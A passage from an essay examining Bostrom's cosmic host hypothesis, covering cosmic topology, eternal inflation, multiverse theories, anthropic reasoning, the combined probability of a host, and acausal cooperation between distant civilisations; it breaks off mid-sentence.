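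Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk also estimated the probability that space is infinite at between 67% and 98%, depending on their prior assumptions about curvature. Someone with no data who gave flat, open and closed space a probability of one third each would get the lower figure. The calculation also assumed that space is simply connected.

### Flat but finite

In some old video games, a spaceship that leaves the right side of the screen reappears on the left, and one that leaves the top reappears at the bottom. The ship's world is flat and finite but has no edge. Three-dimensional space could also be flat and finite without an edge. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that measuring curvature would reveal whether space is infinite. Einstein's equations determine how space curves from place to place, but not its topology,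 which is how space connects as a whole.

Flat space can have 18 topologies, only one of which is simply connected. Open space can have infinitely many, including finite ones, so proving that the universe is flat or open would not prove that it is infinite. Space can also be infinite without meeting Bostrom's conditions. In a slab universe, for example, a traveller going in one direction would return to the start, while the other directions go on for ever.

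Copi and his co-authors belong to the COMPACT collaboration, which looks for signs that space joins up with itself. If it does so on a small enough scale, light from the same place can reach us by two routes. The microwave background comes from a sphere around us about 90 billion light-years across. If a straight path around the universe were shorter than that, the sphere would overlap with a copy of itself, and astronomers would find pairs of circles in the sky with matching patterns of hot and cold spots. Several groups have searched and found none, so the shortest such path through our location must be at least 98.5% of the sphere's diameter.

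This limit applies only to loops that pass through our own location. In many topologies, the length of the shortest loop varies from place to place, and Copi and colleagues report that elsewhere it could be one-sixth as long, or even shorter in one special case. A universe shaped like the video game, with equal sides just long enough to satisfy the current limits, would have only about twice the volume of the observable universe. If p were 10⁻²⁴, the chance that such a universe contained a mature civilisation would be about 2%.

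Fainter statistical patterns could reveal loops somewhat longer than the sphere's diameter. In *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe*, Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for two flat topologies, a perfect three-dimensional map of matter could reveal topology on scales up to 25% larger than the microwave background alone could. Real surveys will do less well, and Copi and colleagues accept that we may never learn the topology if the universe is much larger than what we can see. Failed searches cannot show that space is infinite, although a successful one would show that it is finite in at least one direction.

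Bostrom's remaining condition, homogeneity, is also an extrapolation. Matter is spread fairly evenly through the part of the universe we can see, but nobody can check whether this is true farther out. If an infinite space had galaxies in only one finite region, the number of civilisations would still be limited to what those galaxies could support.

### Eternal inflation

Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a very brief period of extremely fast expansion. Inflation would explain why space looks so flat, since it would have stretched out almost any initial curvature. The slight unevenness of the microwave background also fits what the simplest theories of inflation predict.

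Inflation could make the universe enormous without making it infinite. Physicists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by about 2.7 and volumes by about 20. If inflation lasted a hundred e-folds longer than our region required, the volume of the universe would be larger by a factor of about 10¹³⁰. If stars were equally common throughout, a mature civilisation would be almost certain even if p were as low as 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

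In many versions of the theory, inflation always continues somewhere. An energy field drives it, and random quantum fluctuations make it end earlier in some places than in others. Where it continues, space grows so fast that the inflating volume increases even as parts of it stop inflating. Those parts become a growing number of separate regions, often called bubbles or pocket universes, in which stars and planets can form.

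Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin argue in *Many worlds in one* (2001) that each of these regions is infinite on the inside, even though an outside observer finds it finite at every moment. The observer sees the region growing at its edges for ever, but the inhabitants define "now" differently. They measure time from the end of inflation in their own neighbourhood, so their present includes places where, by the observer's clock, inflation will end only in the remote future. Because the growth never stops, the space in their present is infinite. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, in *Born in an Infinite Universe* (2010), find the same result in all three main types of eternal inflation, and conclude that collisions between bubbles would still leave an infinite connected region.

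George Ellis and William Stoeger dispute this in *A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation* (2010). They point out that the infinite interior comes from treating the bubble as starting at a single point. If it started as a small patch with some width, it would grow towards an infinite state without ever reaching it. David Coule makes a related objection in *Is there paradox with infinite space?* (2003), that eternal inflation could keep an infinite universe infinite but cannot make a finite one infinite.

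This dispute matters less for the cosmic host hypothesis than for cosmology, because a bubble that grows without limit will eventually contain as many stars as the calculation requires, for any p above zero. Ellis and Stoeger can accept this, since the number of stars is finite at every stage.

Whether eternal inflation happens at all matters more. The evidence for inflation does not show that it is eternal, because that depends on the properties of a field that nobody has identified. Astronomers have found no signs of another bubble. A firm discovery that space is closed would count against the simplest bubble models, in which the interior is open. The current evidence for an open universe is too weak and depends too much on assumptions about dark energy to support these models.

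### Can anything physical be infinite?

Ellis makes a more general objection in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* (2006), where he takes up the mathematician David Hilbert's view that nothing in nature is infinite. On this view, infinity is by definition a quantity that nothing can reach. Stoeger, Ellis and Ulrich Kirchner add in *Multiverses and Cosmology* (2004) that an infinite collection of physical things must have come into existence somehow. Adding things one at a time never produces an infinite number, so the whole collection would have to appear at once.

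A believer in infinite space can reply that space was infinite from the beginning, so it never had to grow from a finite size to an infinite one. Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner would still object that infinity is a mathematical idea and not a property that a physical object could have. But physicists describe even a short line as containing infinitely many points, and Ellis concedes that avoiding infinities completely would mean giving up continuous space. Some physicists would gladly give it up, but a ban on infinity that requires this is a substantial theory about nature rather than a matter of logic.

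Even if Ellis is right, the argument for other civilisations could still succeed in a finite universe that is large enough. In an infinite universe, the argument does not require knowing p. But whether a finite universe is large enough depends on p, and there is no agreed lower limit on p.

### Everything possible happens somewhere

If space is infinite, it may contain far more than one advanced civilisation. Garriga and Vilenkin argue that every possible history of a region like our observable universe then occurs infinitely many times. They divide the region's space and time into small cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity in a cell into a finite number of ranges. Quantum mechanics limits how fine these divisions can usefully be, so the number of distinct histories is finite. Garriga and Vilenkin put the number at about exp(10²⁴⁴) at most, and far lower if the cells are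 the size of atoms. An infinite universe contains infinitely many such regions, and every history that the laws of physics allow has some chance of occurring in each region, so all of these histories recur infinitely often.

Some of those regions contain exact copies of everyone on Earth. Tegmark's *Parallel Universes* (2003) estimates that the nearest copy of a given person should be so far away that the distance in metres, written out, has at least 10²⁸ digits.

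Garriga and Vilenkin describe their argument as "far from being a rigorous proof". The claim that most needs support is that there are infinitely many regions. Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2003), treat this as a consequence of inflation, whereas Ellis and G. B. Brundrit assumed an infinite universe when they made a similar argument in 1979. Francisco José Soler Gil and Manuel Alfonseca, in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013), list it among Garriga and Vilenkin's starting assumptions, and it is an assumption for anyone not already convinced that inflation is eternal.

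In *The cosmological model of eternal inflation* (2007), the biologist Eugene Koonin applies the argument to the possibility that the first system able to copy genes and make proteins came together by pure chance. He roughly estimates the probability of this happening in a region the size of our observable universe at less than 10⁻¹⁰¹⁸. In an infinite universe it would happen despite these odds, and living things would find themselves only in the regions where it had. A finite universe would need nearly 800 extra e-folds of inflation to make up for such odds. Koonin says that his explanation depends entirely on eternal inflation.

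Garriga and Vilenkin claim more than the existence of a host requires. It is enough that mature civilisations have some chance of arising in each of infinitely many regions, even if no region exactly repeats another. But if the full argument is correct, every kind of civilisation that physics permits exists, including cruel ones, generous ones and ones that care only about their own planet. Garriga and Vilenkin add that lucky fluctuations of energy could keep a small share of civilisations alive long after the stars have died. Infinitely many would outlast any given length of time, though the longer the time, the smaller their share of the total.

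### Other kinds of multiverse

String theory, an attempt to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings, requires extra dimensions of space that are curled up too small to see. They could curl up in a vast number of ways (an often quoted figure is 10⁵⁰⁰), and each would give a different set of particles and forces. Physicists call this range of possibilities the landscape. Bostrom notes that each possibility might correspond to a universe in a vast multiverse.

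The landscape only describes states that could exist. Eternal inflation could make many of them real, because different bubbles could settle into different states. Steven Weinberg gave one argument for this picture in 1987. He reasoned that if the energy density of empty space varied between universes, observers would find a value small enough for galaxies to form but probably not zero. Astronomers found evidence of a small positive value in 1998. However, no experiment has confirmed string theory, and some string theorists now suspect that most of the supposed states with positive energy density, the kind our universe has, are inconsistent.

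Many universes in the landscape would probably have no stars or chemistry, so the chance of an advanced civilisation arising in them would be zero. Infinitely many bubbles with physics like ours would already be enough to produce advanced civilisations, so the landscape does little to raise the chance that they exist. It matters more because it could allow some hosts to have powers that our physics rules out.

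The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics also implies a multiverse. Quantum theory gives probabilities for the possible results of an experiment. Most interpretations hold that only one result occurs, but many-worlds holds that they all do, each in its own branch of reality. Even a small, finite universe would then have branches in which life arose against enormous odds and developed into an advanced civilisation. Bostrom is cautious about this argument, because such branches may carry so little weight that they should hardly count in our decisions.

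No currently feasible experiment would distinguish many-worlds from its main rivals. In a 2025 *Nature* survey, about 15% of responding physicists favoured it, compared with 36% for the older Copenhagen interpretation. Garriga and Vilenkin stress that their argument does not require many-worlds. The distant regions they describe lie in ordinary space, and they call them "unquestionably real", though that claim again depends on eternal inflation.

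### Many civilisations, mostly out of reach

Garriga and Vilenkin suggest that, given enough time, people might travel to other regions and compare histories. The accelerating expansion of the universe makes this unlikely for almost all regions. Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that nothing sent from here, even at the speed of light, could ever reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light-years from us, so we could reach only about 5% of its volume. Other civilisations in our universe face the same limit, if dark energy behaves the same way everywhere. Separate bubbles and branches are even harder to reach.

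In an infinite universe, any one civilisation could control only a vanishing fraction of space. On the looser reading of Bostrom's definition, civilisations could still dominate as a group, but only if they are common enough. In Hanson and his colleagues' model, expanding civilisations already control nearly half of space and will eventually control almost all of it.

With p at 10⁻²⁴, by contrast, there would be about one civilisation for every hundred regions the size of our observable universe. If each expanded as far as physics allows, together they would control less than 0.05% of space. A larger universe would not raise that share, because the number of empty regions would grow in proportion to the number of civilisations. Even with infinitely many civilisations, almost everything that happened on a large scale would happen without their involvement.

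## How strong the routes to a host are when combined

Our existence may be evidence about how many civilisations there are. According to the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), it favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Suppose you think the cosmos is equally likely to contain one civilisation or 1,000 of the same size. The larger cosmos has 1,000 times as many people you might have been, so SIA multiplies its odds by 1,000. This raises its probability from 50% to about 99.9% without any astronomical evidence.

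The odds stay even under the main rival to SIA, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count as relevantly like yourself. Somebody exists to be drawn whether the cosmos has one civilisation or 1,000, so your existence alone favours neither possibility.

### Possible people and actual people

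Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends SIA with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are in one of the rooms but have not yet seen its number. The probability of tails is 50% under SSA and 99% under SIA. You then learn that you are in room 7, which has a one in ten chance after heads but only a one in 1,000 chance after tails. This raises the probability of heads to 99% under SSA and to 50% under SIA.

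If God had created both groups, everyone would agree that, before seeing your room number, you were probably in the larger one. Olum thinks the same should hold when a coin decides which group God creates, so people who might have existed should count in the same way as people who do. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom replies that you were never drawn from a pool of possible people, because you could not have discovered that you didn't exist.

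SSA also has an uncomfortable consequence, the doomsday argument. Olum put the number of people born so far at roughly 60 billion. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you initially consider the two equally likely. Under SSA, a birth rank as low as yours is 1,000 times more likely if the total is 200 billion, so you become 99.9% confident that humanity will end relatively soon. SIA exactly cancels this shift, because a total of 200 trillion includes 1,000 times as many people you might have been.

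Users of SSA also have to choose a reference class. Olum changes the story so that heads produces ten humans, and tails produces ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in the remaining rooms. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, finding that you are a human in room 7 makes heads 99% likely. If they don't, the chance stays at 50%. The same difficulty arises with aliens and superintelligences, and nobody knows how to decide whether they are enough like people to be included.

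### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment in Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*. Physicists have two theories left, and their evidence favours neither. The first implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. Bostrom thinks this is absurd. He adds that if a person gave an infinite universe any chance at all to begin with, SIA would make them certain that the universe is infinite, and measurements of curvature and disputes about inflation would be irrelevant to whether it is.

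Olum mostly accepts the philosopher's reasoning but suggests a way to soften the result. Suppose a stranger promises you $10 tomorrow if you hand over a dollar today. You refuse, so you presumably put the chance that he will pay below one in ten. If he promises $10 million, you still refuse, and your confidence must now be below one in 10 million. Perhaps a theory should likewise start with less credibility the larger the universe it describes, which would cancel the boost from SIA.

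Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reply that cosmologists show no such reluctance to believe in large universes. They also change the example so that a penalty for size would not favor either theory. The two theories now agree about the size of the cosmos, but one implies a trillion times as many observers in it. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 that the theory with more observers is true, and the experiment indicates that it is false. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, but he had given the other theory only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. He therefore still thinks his theory is far more likely, and accepts the same bet on a second experiment.

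This stubbornness also worries Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, because fraud or incompetence could explain almost any experiment that went against the philosopher. According to *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012), however, the philosopher's real mistake is to be certain that no third theory with a large population could be true. Without that certainty, he could accept that the experiment had refuted his favourite theory and move to another with a large population. He would then respond better to evidence, but this changes little for the cosmic host hypothesis, because a supporter of SIA who gave up on one heavily populated cosmos would come to believe in another, and hardly ever in an empty one.

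Other defenders of SIA point out that its rivals are just as presumptuous. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* describes a second philosopher who uses SSA and stays neutral between the physicists' theories. When the physicists work out where Earth would lie in the cosmos on each theory, she becomes virtually certain that the theory with the smaller population is true, just as the person in room 7 became confident of heads. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives the example of a bomb that will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 is 47. If it doesn't explode, humanity will probably have an immense future. Anyone who accepts the doomsday argument should expect 47, because a short future would make their own early birth unsurprising. That seems at least as bad as telling physicists to cancel an experiment.

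Some methods avoid the philosopher's conclusion without a bare appeal to SSA. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a woman called Alice and ask how likely it is both that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she is the one selected from all M observers. The chance that such a person exists is proportional to M, and the chance of selecting her is 1/M, so the two factors cancel. Her existence then tells her only that the cosmos has at least one observer. If there are N places where observers could arise, each with probability q, the evidence favours values of q in proportion to:

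1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

This rises steeply until q is around 1/N and then levels off. With a million suitable planets, Alice learns that q is probably not much below one in a million, but she cannot tell one in 1,000 from one in ten. If she counted only the chance that she exists, as Neal recommends, she could become 99.9% confident that life begins on more than one suitable planet in 1,000, without knowing any biology. Brewer and colleagues consider this another form of the presumptuous philosopher's mistake. They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, but they leave the formal theory to later work.

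All of these principles have strange implications, and philosophers disagree about which are worse. Someone who is unsure between SIA and its rivals should therefore raise their estimate of how many civilisations exist, but remain uncertain about it.

### Why SIA is not a route of its own

Bostrom includes SIA in his 2024 list but writes that it is not really "a way for it to be the case" that a host exists. A simulator or a distant civilisation would be a host, or part of one, whereas SIA is a rule for weighing evidence. It can only raise the probability of the routes that involve many observers. Someone who used it to raise their confidence in a large universe and then added it as a separate reason would count it twice. Bostrom notes that other theories reject SIA but doesn't mention that he rejected it himself in 2002.

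SIA also gives less support to a *powerful* host than it may seem to. It favours a cosmos with many young civilisations, but it is not evidence that they mature, unless the mature ones run simulations of people like us. For example, two worlds might each contain 1,000 civilisations at humanity's level. In the first, all of them soon die out. In the second, all of them mature and have a million times as many descendants. SIA favours the second world by a factor of about a million. But you also know that you live at an early stage, and only about one person in a million does so in the second world, which cancels the advantage. The same cancellation blocks the doomsday argument.

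This distinction matters because we have seen no sign of other civilisations. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that SIA should lead us to expect a crowded universe, and suggests that supporters of SIA therefore need something that suppresses observers, such as a destructive infection. If that explanation were right, the evidence for many civilisations would also be evidence that many of them are destroyed.

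### The quantum coin

SIA also affects what the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would imply about a host. Bostrom imagines a fair quantum coin that decides whether a simulator arises. Suppose heads leads to 999 simulated histories alongside one real history, tails leads to only the real one, and every history contains the same number of people.

If only one result occurs and you reject SIA, the chance of heads is 50%, and after heads 999 people in 1,000 are simulated. The chance that you are simulated is therefore 0.5 × 0.999, or just under 50%. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, each in a branch with half the total weight. After weighting, the heads branch contributes 0.5 × 999 = 499.5 simulated histories and 0.5 of a real one, and the tails branch contributes another 0.5 of a real one. The chance that you are simulated is then 499.5/500.5, or about 99.8%.

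A supporter of SIA would reach 99.8% in a single world as well, because heads implies 1,000 times as many people as tails. Olum counts this in favour of SIA, since he finds it strange that our expectations about something like the survival of humanity should depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics. Bostrom and Ćirković see the dependence as an opportunity to get evidence about which interpretation is right. In one of their examples, a branch with a weight of 10⁻³⁰ contains 10⁵⁰ observers, and a branch with nearly all the weight contains only 10¹⁰. Finding ourselves in the first branch would be strong evidence for many-worlds, because it would be almost impossible in a single world but is what most observers would find if both branches were real. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) discusses a doubt about such reasoning, namely whether the mere existence of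 a branch with so little weight can explain anything.

Many-worlds changes what you should believe about yourself in the coin case, but not the expected amount of simulation. In a single world, there is a 50% chance of 999 simulated histories and a 50% chance of none, so the expected number is 499.5. If many-worlds is true, 999 simulated histories certainly exist, but in a branch with half the weight, so the weighted number is also 499.5. Similarly, a 50% chance that a simulator exists becomes a certainty that one exists in a branch with half the weight.

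Whether this matters depends on what a person cares about. Someone who wants to reduce suffering across the whole cosmos has no obvious reason to change their plans, but someone who wants to know whether their own world might be switched off has good reason to take more interest. Many-worlds is therefore a stronger reason to believe that a host exists than to give a host more weight in impersonal decisions.

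### Gods

Bostrom gives gods only two sentences in his list of routes, saying that some religious views support the existence of supernatural beings and that a powerful deity would meet his definition of a host. He doesn't assess any argument for or against God, so readers have to supply their own probability. A god who created and sustains everything would fit the definition better than any other candidate, because such a being would dominate the cosmos alone rather than as one member of a large group.

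*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, by the religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, goes further and applies the name "God" to every kind of host. Cannon uses "God" to mean whatever functions as God, and he thinks the host is God "in function, if not also name". He finds many parallels with Mormon teaching, in which there are several gods, intelligence has no beginning, and the gods establish laws so that less advanced beings can learn to become like them.

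Cannon also thinks it is incoherent to trust that humans will become superhuman while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. If there are many civilisations like ours and they usually succeed, others have probably succeeded before us. But someone could be hopeful about humanity and still think that life begins so rarely that there may have been no other civilisations before us.

Whether the host counts as God depends on what a person requires of God. Many believers expect God to have made the world, to be perfectly good, to know each of them, and to be worthy of worship. None of the beings that might make up the host is good by definition. A simulator would have made our world, but perhaps only for amusement. A civilisation in another galaxy did not make our world and may never learn that Earth exists. A superintelligence that humans build could know each of us well, but it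 would be our creation.

Cannon tries to show that the host would be good with what he calls the Compassion Argument, that superintelligences of similar power would tend to cooperate and that, at its limit, their cooperation would be practically indistinguishable from compassion. This might describe how they would treat one another, but humans are far weaker than any of them, and people who cooperate well among themselves have often been cruel to animals and to conquered neighbours. The host could fill some of God's roles without deserving anyone's trust, and "God" is a misleading name for something that might be indifferent to us.

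### Superintelligences that do not exist yet

The last route on Bostrom's list, a superintelligence that humans build in the future, is the only one that depends on what people do. Bostrom includes it because he counts everything that exists anywhere in space and time, including the future. Mindplex found this odd, questioning how something that does not exist yet could be present and active now, and suggested that it might act on its own past through loops in time. Bostrom's claim does not require such loops.

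A human-made superintelligence could reach only about 5% of the observable universe, and it would dominate only if it had few rivals. In an infinite universe with many other civilisations, it would be one of a vast number of host members, but in a small universe where life arose only once, it might be the most powerful thing ever to exist. This route therefore supports the hypothesis most when the argument from a large universe fails.

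### Adding up the chances

A host exists if at least one route succeeds, and Bostrom gives this as a reason for thinking that there probably is one. How much having several routes raises the probability of a host depends on how the routes are related. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 20% chance to a simulator that counts as a host, 50% to advanced civilisations elsewhere, and 30% to a sufficiently powerful superintelligence built by humans. If the three routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance of a host is 72%.

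It could also be that the less likely routes succeed only when the most likely one does. Perhaps humans are simulated, or will build a superintelligence of this power, only if other civilisations in the cosmos mature too. The two smaller figures then add nothing, and the total is 50%. At the other extreme, if no two routes could succeed together, the figures would add up to 100%.

The routes are probably somewhere between independent and nested, because all three require that some civilisation can reach technological maturity or come close to it. Suppose there is a 75% chance that this is possible. To match the original figures, the three routes must have chances of about 27%, 67% and 40% if it is possible, and zero if it isn't. If they are otherwise independent, their combined chance is 64%. Adding an independent 10% chance of a god raises that to about 68%.

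The weakest part of these calculations is the figures themselves, which are treated as settled. The figure for civilisations elsewhere depends on how rare life is, how large the universe is and whether SIA is true. A firm supporter of SIA might set it at 99%, and the other routes would then add little to the total. Someone who rejected SIA and thought the universe finite might set it at 5%, which would lower the total to about 47% if the routes are independent.

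### What the total leaves out

The more kinds of host we count, the less we learn from being told that one exists, because hosts could want different things. A simulator might want an accurate experiment or an entertaining one, a distant civilisation might want allies or nothing from us, and a god might want worship. What a superintelligence built by humans wants will depend partly on how we build it, so if it were the only host, we could not use its wishes to decide in advance what to build.

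Bostrom recognises that the type of host matters. In an appendix, he considers a host made up of superintelligences built by civilisations like ours. Between them, these superintelligences might already have every goal we could give our own, so they might think it fair for us to add another of the usual sort. He warns that this reasoning is shaky, partly because a supernatural host, or one whose members mostly had other origins, might prefer different values.

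The 2026 commentary *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether the concept is coherent, since the host's members could have very different preferences. On its reading, Bostrom assumes that these preferences overlap enough for us to treat the host as one thing. Even the preferences of a single type of host are hard to infer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we are entitled to any prior views about the aims of people who run simulations.

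The full 72% in the example above would support a particular way of behaving only if every kind of host on the list wanted it. If only simulators cared whether humans preserved accurate historical records, the probability that a host with this wish exists would be at most 20%. If the routes are independent, there is also a 25% chance that at least two of them succeed, and the hosts might then make conflicting demands.

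## How a host could influence places it cannot reach

A host controls a place if it can bring about an outcome there whatever the inhabitants decide. It influences a place if its wishes affect what the inhabitants decide. A parent controls what a baby eats, but can only influence what a grown-up son eats in another country. Since any one civilisation can reach only a tiny part of a large cosmos, it would have to rely on influence almost everywhere.

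### Why a host might care and still hold back

A host may also choose not to use its control, like the parents in Bostrom's farm example who decline to use the serum. Their respect for the child's autonomy also limits how they can influence the child. Letting the child drive the tractor would be harmless, but threatening to disinherit the child would be nearly as bad as using the serum. A host that held back out of respect for human freedom would presumably avoid large threats and bribes too. A simulator who wanted to see how civilisations develop when left alone could not even drop hints.

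A member of the host might care about distant people for their own sake, or because other members will react to how those people behave. Bostrom suggests that concern about such reactions could help members coordinate even if they want very different things.

### Contact, delay and intermediaries

A host will later be able to reach some places that it cannot reach today. If humans expected to meet a civilisation that punished cruelty to animals, they would have an ordinary self-interested reason to treat animals better now, provided that the civilisation could find out about the past and cared about it. Humans might even meet a superintelligence they had built, rather than a civilisation from elsewhere. But in an infinite universe, almost all civilisations are too far away ever to reach Earth.

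A simulator could influence a simulation without travelling to it, and could leave it alone for as long as its purpose required before acting. Bostrom notes that a simulator might be able to continue the lives of people who had died in the simulation. He compares this delayed action to the religious view that God shapes the fate of souls more directly after death, once they have had enough opportunity to use their free will. Such rewards influence people only if they expect them, but a simulator that needs people to behave as if nobody were watching cannot announce a reward without spoiling the simulation.

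The possibility of simulators can affect even places that no simulator controls. Suppose that restraint means giving up 1 unit of something a civilisation values, and that the civilisation sees a 10% chance of living in a simulation whose owner will later reward restraint with 20 units. The expected reward is 2 units, which is more than it gives up. A civilisation that reasons this way will restrain itself even if it is in base reality, where it has no simulator to reward it. In 2022, Bostrom listed this kind of uncertainty about one's place in the cosmos among the ways a host might coordinate. However, the 10% is hard to justify, and if an owner who would punish restraint just as heavily is equally likely, the expected reward is zero.

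Influence can also pass through an intermediary. Bostrom imagines a worker whom only a junior manager can affect directly, and a senior manager who can affect the junior manager. The worker has to heed the junior manager, but should also consider what the senior manager wants, because that partly determines how the junior manager will respond. A simulator living inside a larger simulation would be in the junior manager's position, as would a nearby civilisation that depended on the goodwill of a distant alliance. Influence is less likely to get through a long chain. If a chain has three links and each has a 30% chance of holding, there is less than a 3% chance that the top will influence the bottom.

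The local powers on Earth are human societies, which currently take no notice of any host. Bostrom thinks higher norms could still matter, because a person accused of breaking a local rule can argue that it conflicts with a higher one. He concedes that the argument will probably fail if the accusers would need to reflect for a long time to accept it.

He also suggests that a civilisation might simply want to avoid the disapproval of others. Those others could disapprove of a type of act, such as torture, without knowing about every instance of it. The civilisation would respond to what it imagined they would think, so they would not need to send a signal or offer a reward.

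### Rewards based on a prediction

A host could also influence agents it will never meet by acting within its own region. Suppose humans care about animals everywhere, and a civilisation in an unreachable galaxy wants every species to preserve its historical records. The civilisation models young species like ours, and looks after the animals in its own galaxy only if the model predicts that those species will keep good records. Humans who knew about this policy would have a reason to keep good records, even though no signal ever passed between them and the civilisation.

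For this to work, the civilisation has to predict human behaviour without observing any humans, perhaps by studying or simulating many evolved species. Humans have to care about something in the distant galaxy. They also need some idea of the policy, which is the hardest condition to meet because they can just as easily imagine another civilisation that rewards destroying records.

It is also unclear why the civilisation would keep its side of the arrangement. By the time it decides how to treat its animals, it has already run the model, and humans will never find out what it decides. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would still keep its side when its choice is linked to someone else's but does not affect it.

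### A prisoner's dilemma with someone like you

In acausal coordination, agents who cannot communicate or affect each other coordinate by reasoning about each other's choices. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma. You and a stranger sit in separate rooms, and each of you can give up 1 point to give the other 3. If you both do, you each gain 2. If neither of you does, you both get nothing. If only you do, you lose 1 and the stranger gains 3.

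Causal decision theorists judge an option by what it would cause. Your choice has no effect on the other room, so they treat the probability that the stranger pays as a fixed number, p. You can expect pb − c if you pay and pb if you don't, so refusing is better by c whatever p is.

Evidential decision theorists judge an option by what you should expect to happen, given that you choose it. If the stranger thinks much as you do, your own choice is evidence about theirs. Let p₁ be the probability that the stranger pays if you pay, and p₂ the probability that the stranger pays if you refuse. Paying is then worth p₁b − c and refusing is worth p₂b, so paying is better when (p₁ − p₂)b is greater than c. If d stands for the difference p₁ − p₂, the condition is:

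db > c

With b at 3 and c at 1, paying is better only if d is more than one third. If the stranger has an 80% chance of doing the same as you, whichever option you choose, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Paying is then worth 1.4 and refusing 0.6. If the chance is only 60%, d is 0.2, and refusing is better because it is worth 1.2 and paying 0.8.

The evidential answer is most attractive when the stranger is an exact copy of you in an identical room, because you will either both pay or both refuse, and you would prefer that you both pay. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" in 1983. Oesterheld (2017) applied it to the whole cosmos in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

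### Is your own choice really evidence?

Causal decision theorists accept that similar people tend to choose alike, but they deny that this is a reason to pay, because getting good news about the stranger is not the same as making something good happen. Oesterheld discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky that seems to support them. A gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11% of non-chewers. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk for both groups, but most people who chew it have the gene, so chewing it looks like bad news about your own health. It seems that an evidential decision theorist would have to avoid gum.

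Oesterheld replies that the gene probably works by making people crave gum. Someone who decides about gum by studying the figures is not acting on a craving, so the decision is weak evidence about their genes. He adds that the gene links chewing to abscesses by causing both, whereas similar reasoners are linked by logic, because two copies of the same calculation give the same answer. Some decision theories, including Yudkowsky's, recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with the copy.

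These replies have not persuaded most philosophers. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it along with an extra $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the box, but only if it predicted you would leave the $1,000. In a survey David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% of professional philosophers favored taking the extra money, as causal decision theorists advise, and about 20% favored leaving it. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking it.

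A causal decision theorist can still have reason to cooperate with future copies of herself. If she knew that someone would copy her tomorrow and make the copies play a prisoner's dilemma, she would commit today to cooperating, because her commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. This reasoning doesn't extend to aliens who already exist. Oesterheld suggests that it covers more cases if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, because new near-copies of each person then constantly appear in other branches.

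She might also admit that she could be wrong about decision theory. Suppose she gives the evidential view a 5% chance, and cooperating would gain 1,000 units on that view but lose 1 unit on her own. Cooperating then looks like a very good bet. But by the same reasoning, any theory with large enough stakes would determine her decisions, however unlikely she thought it was.

### From two people to a large world

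A larger number of people can make up for a weaker correlation between their decisions. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, each of 20 players can either give $2 to each of the other 19 or take $5. Each player receives $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. Suppose each of the other players is more likely to give if you give than if you take, by the same amount d. Giving then has the higher expected payoff if 38d is greater than 5, so d only has to be above about 13%.

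In Oesterheld's cosmic version, the players are distant agents with different values who care about what happens everywhere. One might care only about reducing suffering but live where hardly any is left. She could reduce it by 1 more unit, or do 100 units of good for agents elsewhere who also value art, science and exploration. Far away, an art lover lives among plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that would be easy to relieve. Both would be better off by their own standards if each put some effort into the other's values. They cannot make a deal, but if they think alike, each can take her own willingness to help as evidence of the other's. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

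Distant agents are rarely close copies of you, so your correlation with each of them may be slight. Oesterheld answers that there are very many of them. Even if 99.99% have no correlation with you, the remainder might number a billion. If your cooperation raises each remaining agent's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, you can expect 10 million more cooperators.

That alone does not show that you should cooperate. Some of those who think like you also share your values, and they will make sacrifices when you do. Suppose that N agents have different values from yours and M have the same values. Your cooperation makes each of the N more likely to cooperate by d and each of the M by s. Every cooperator with different values adds b to what you care about, and every cooperator with your values, yourself included, gives up c. Cooperating pays if:

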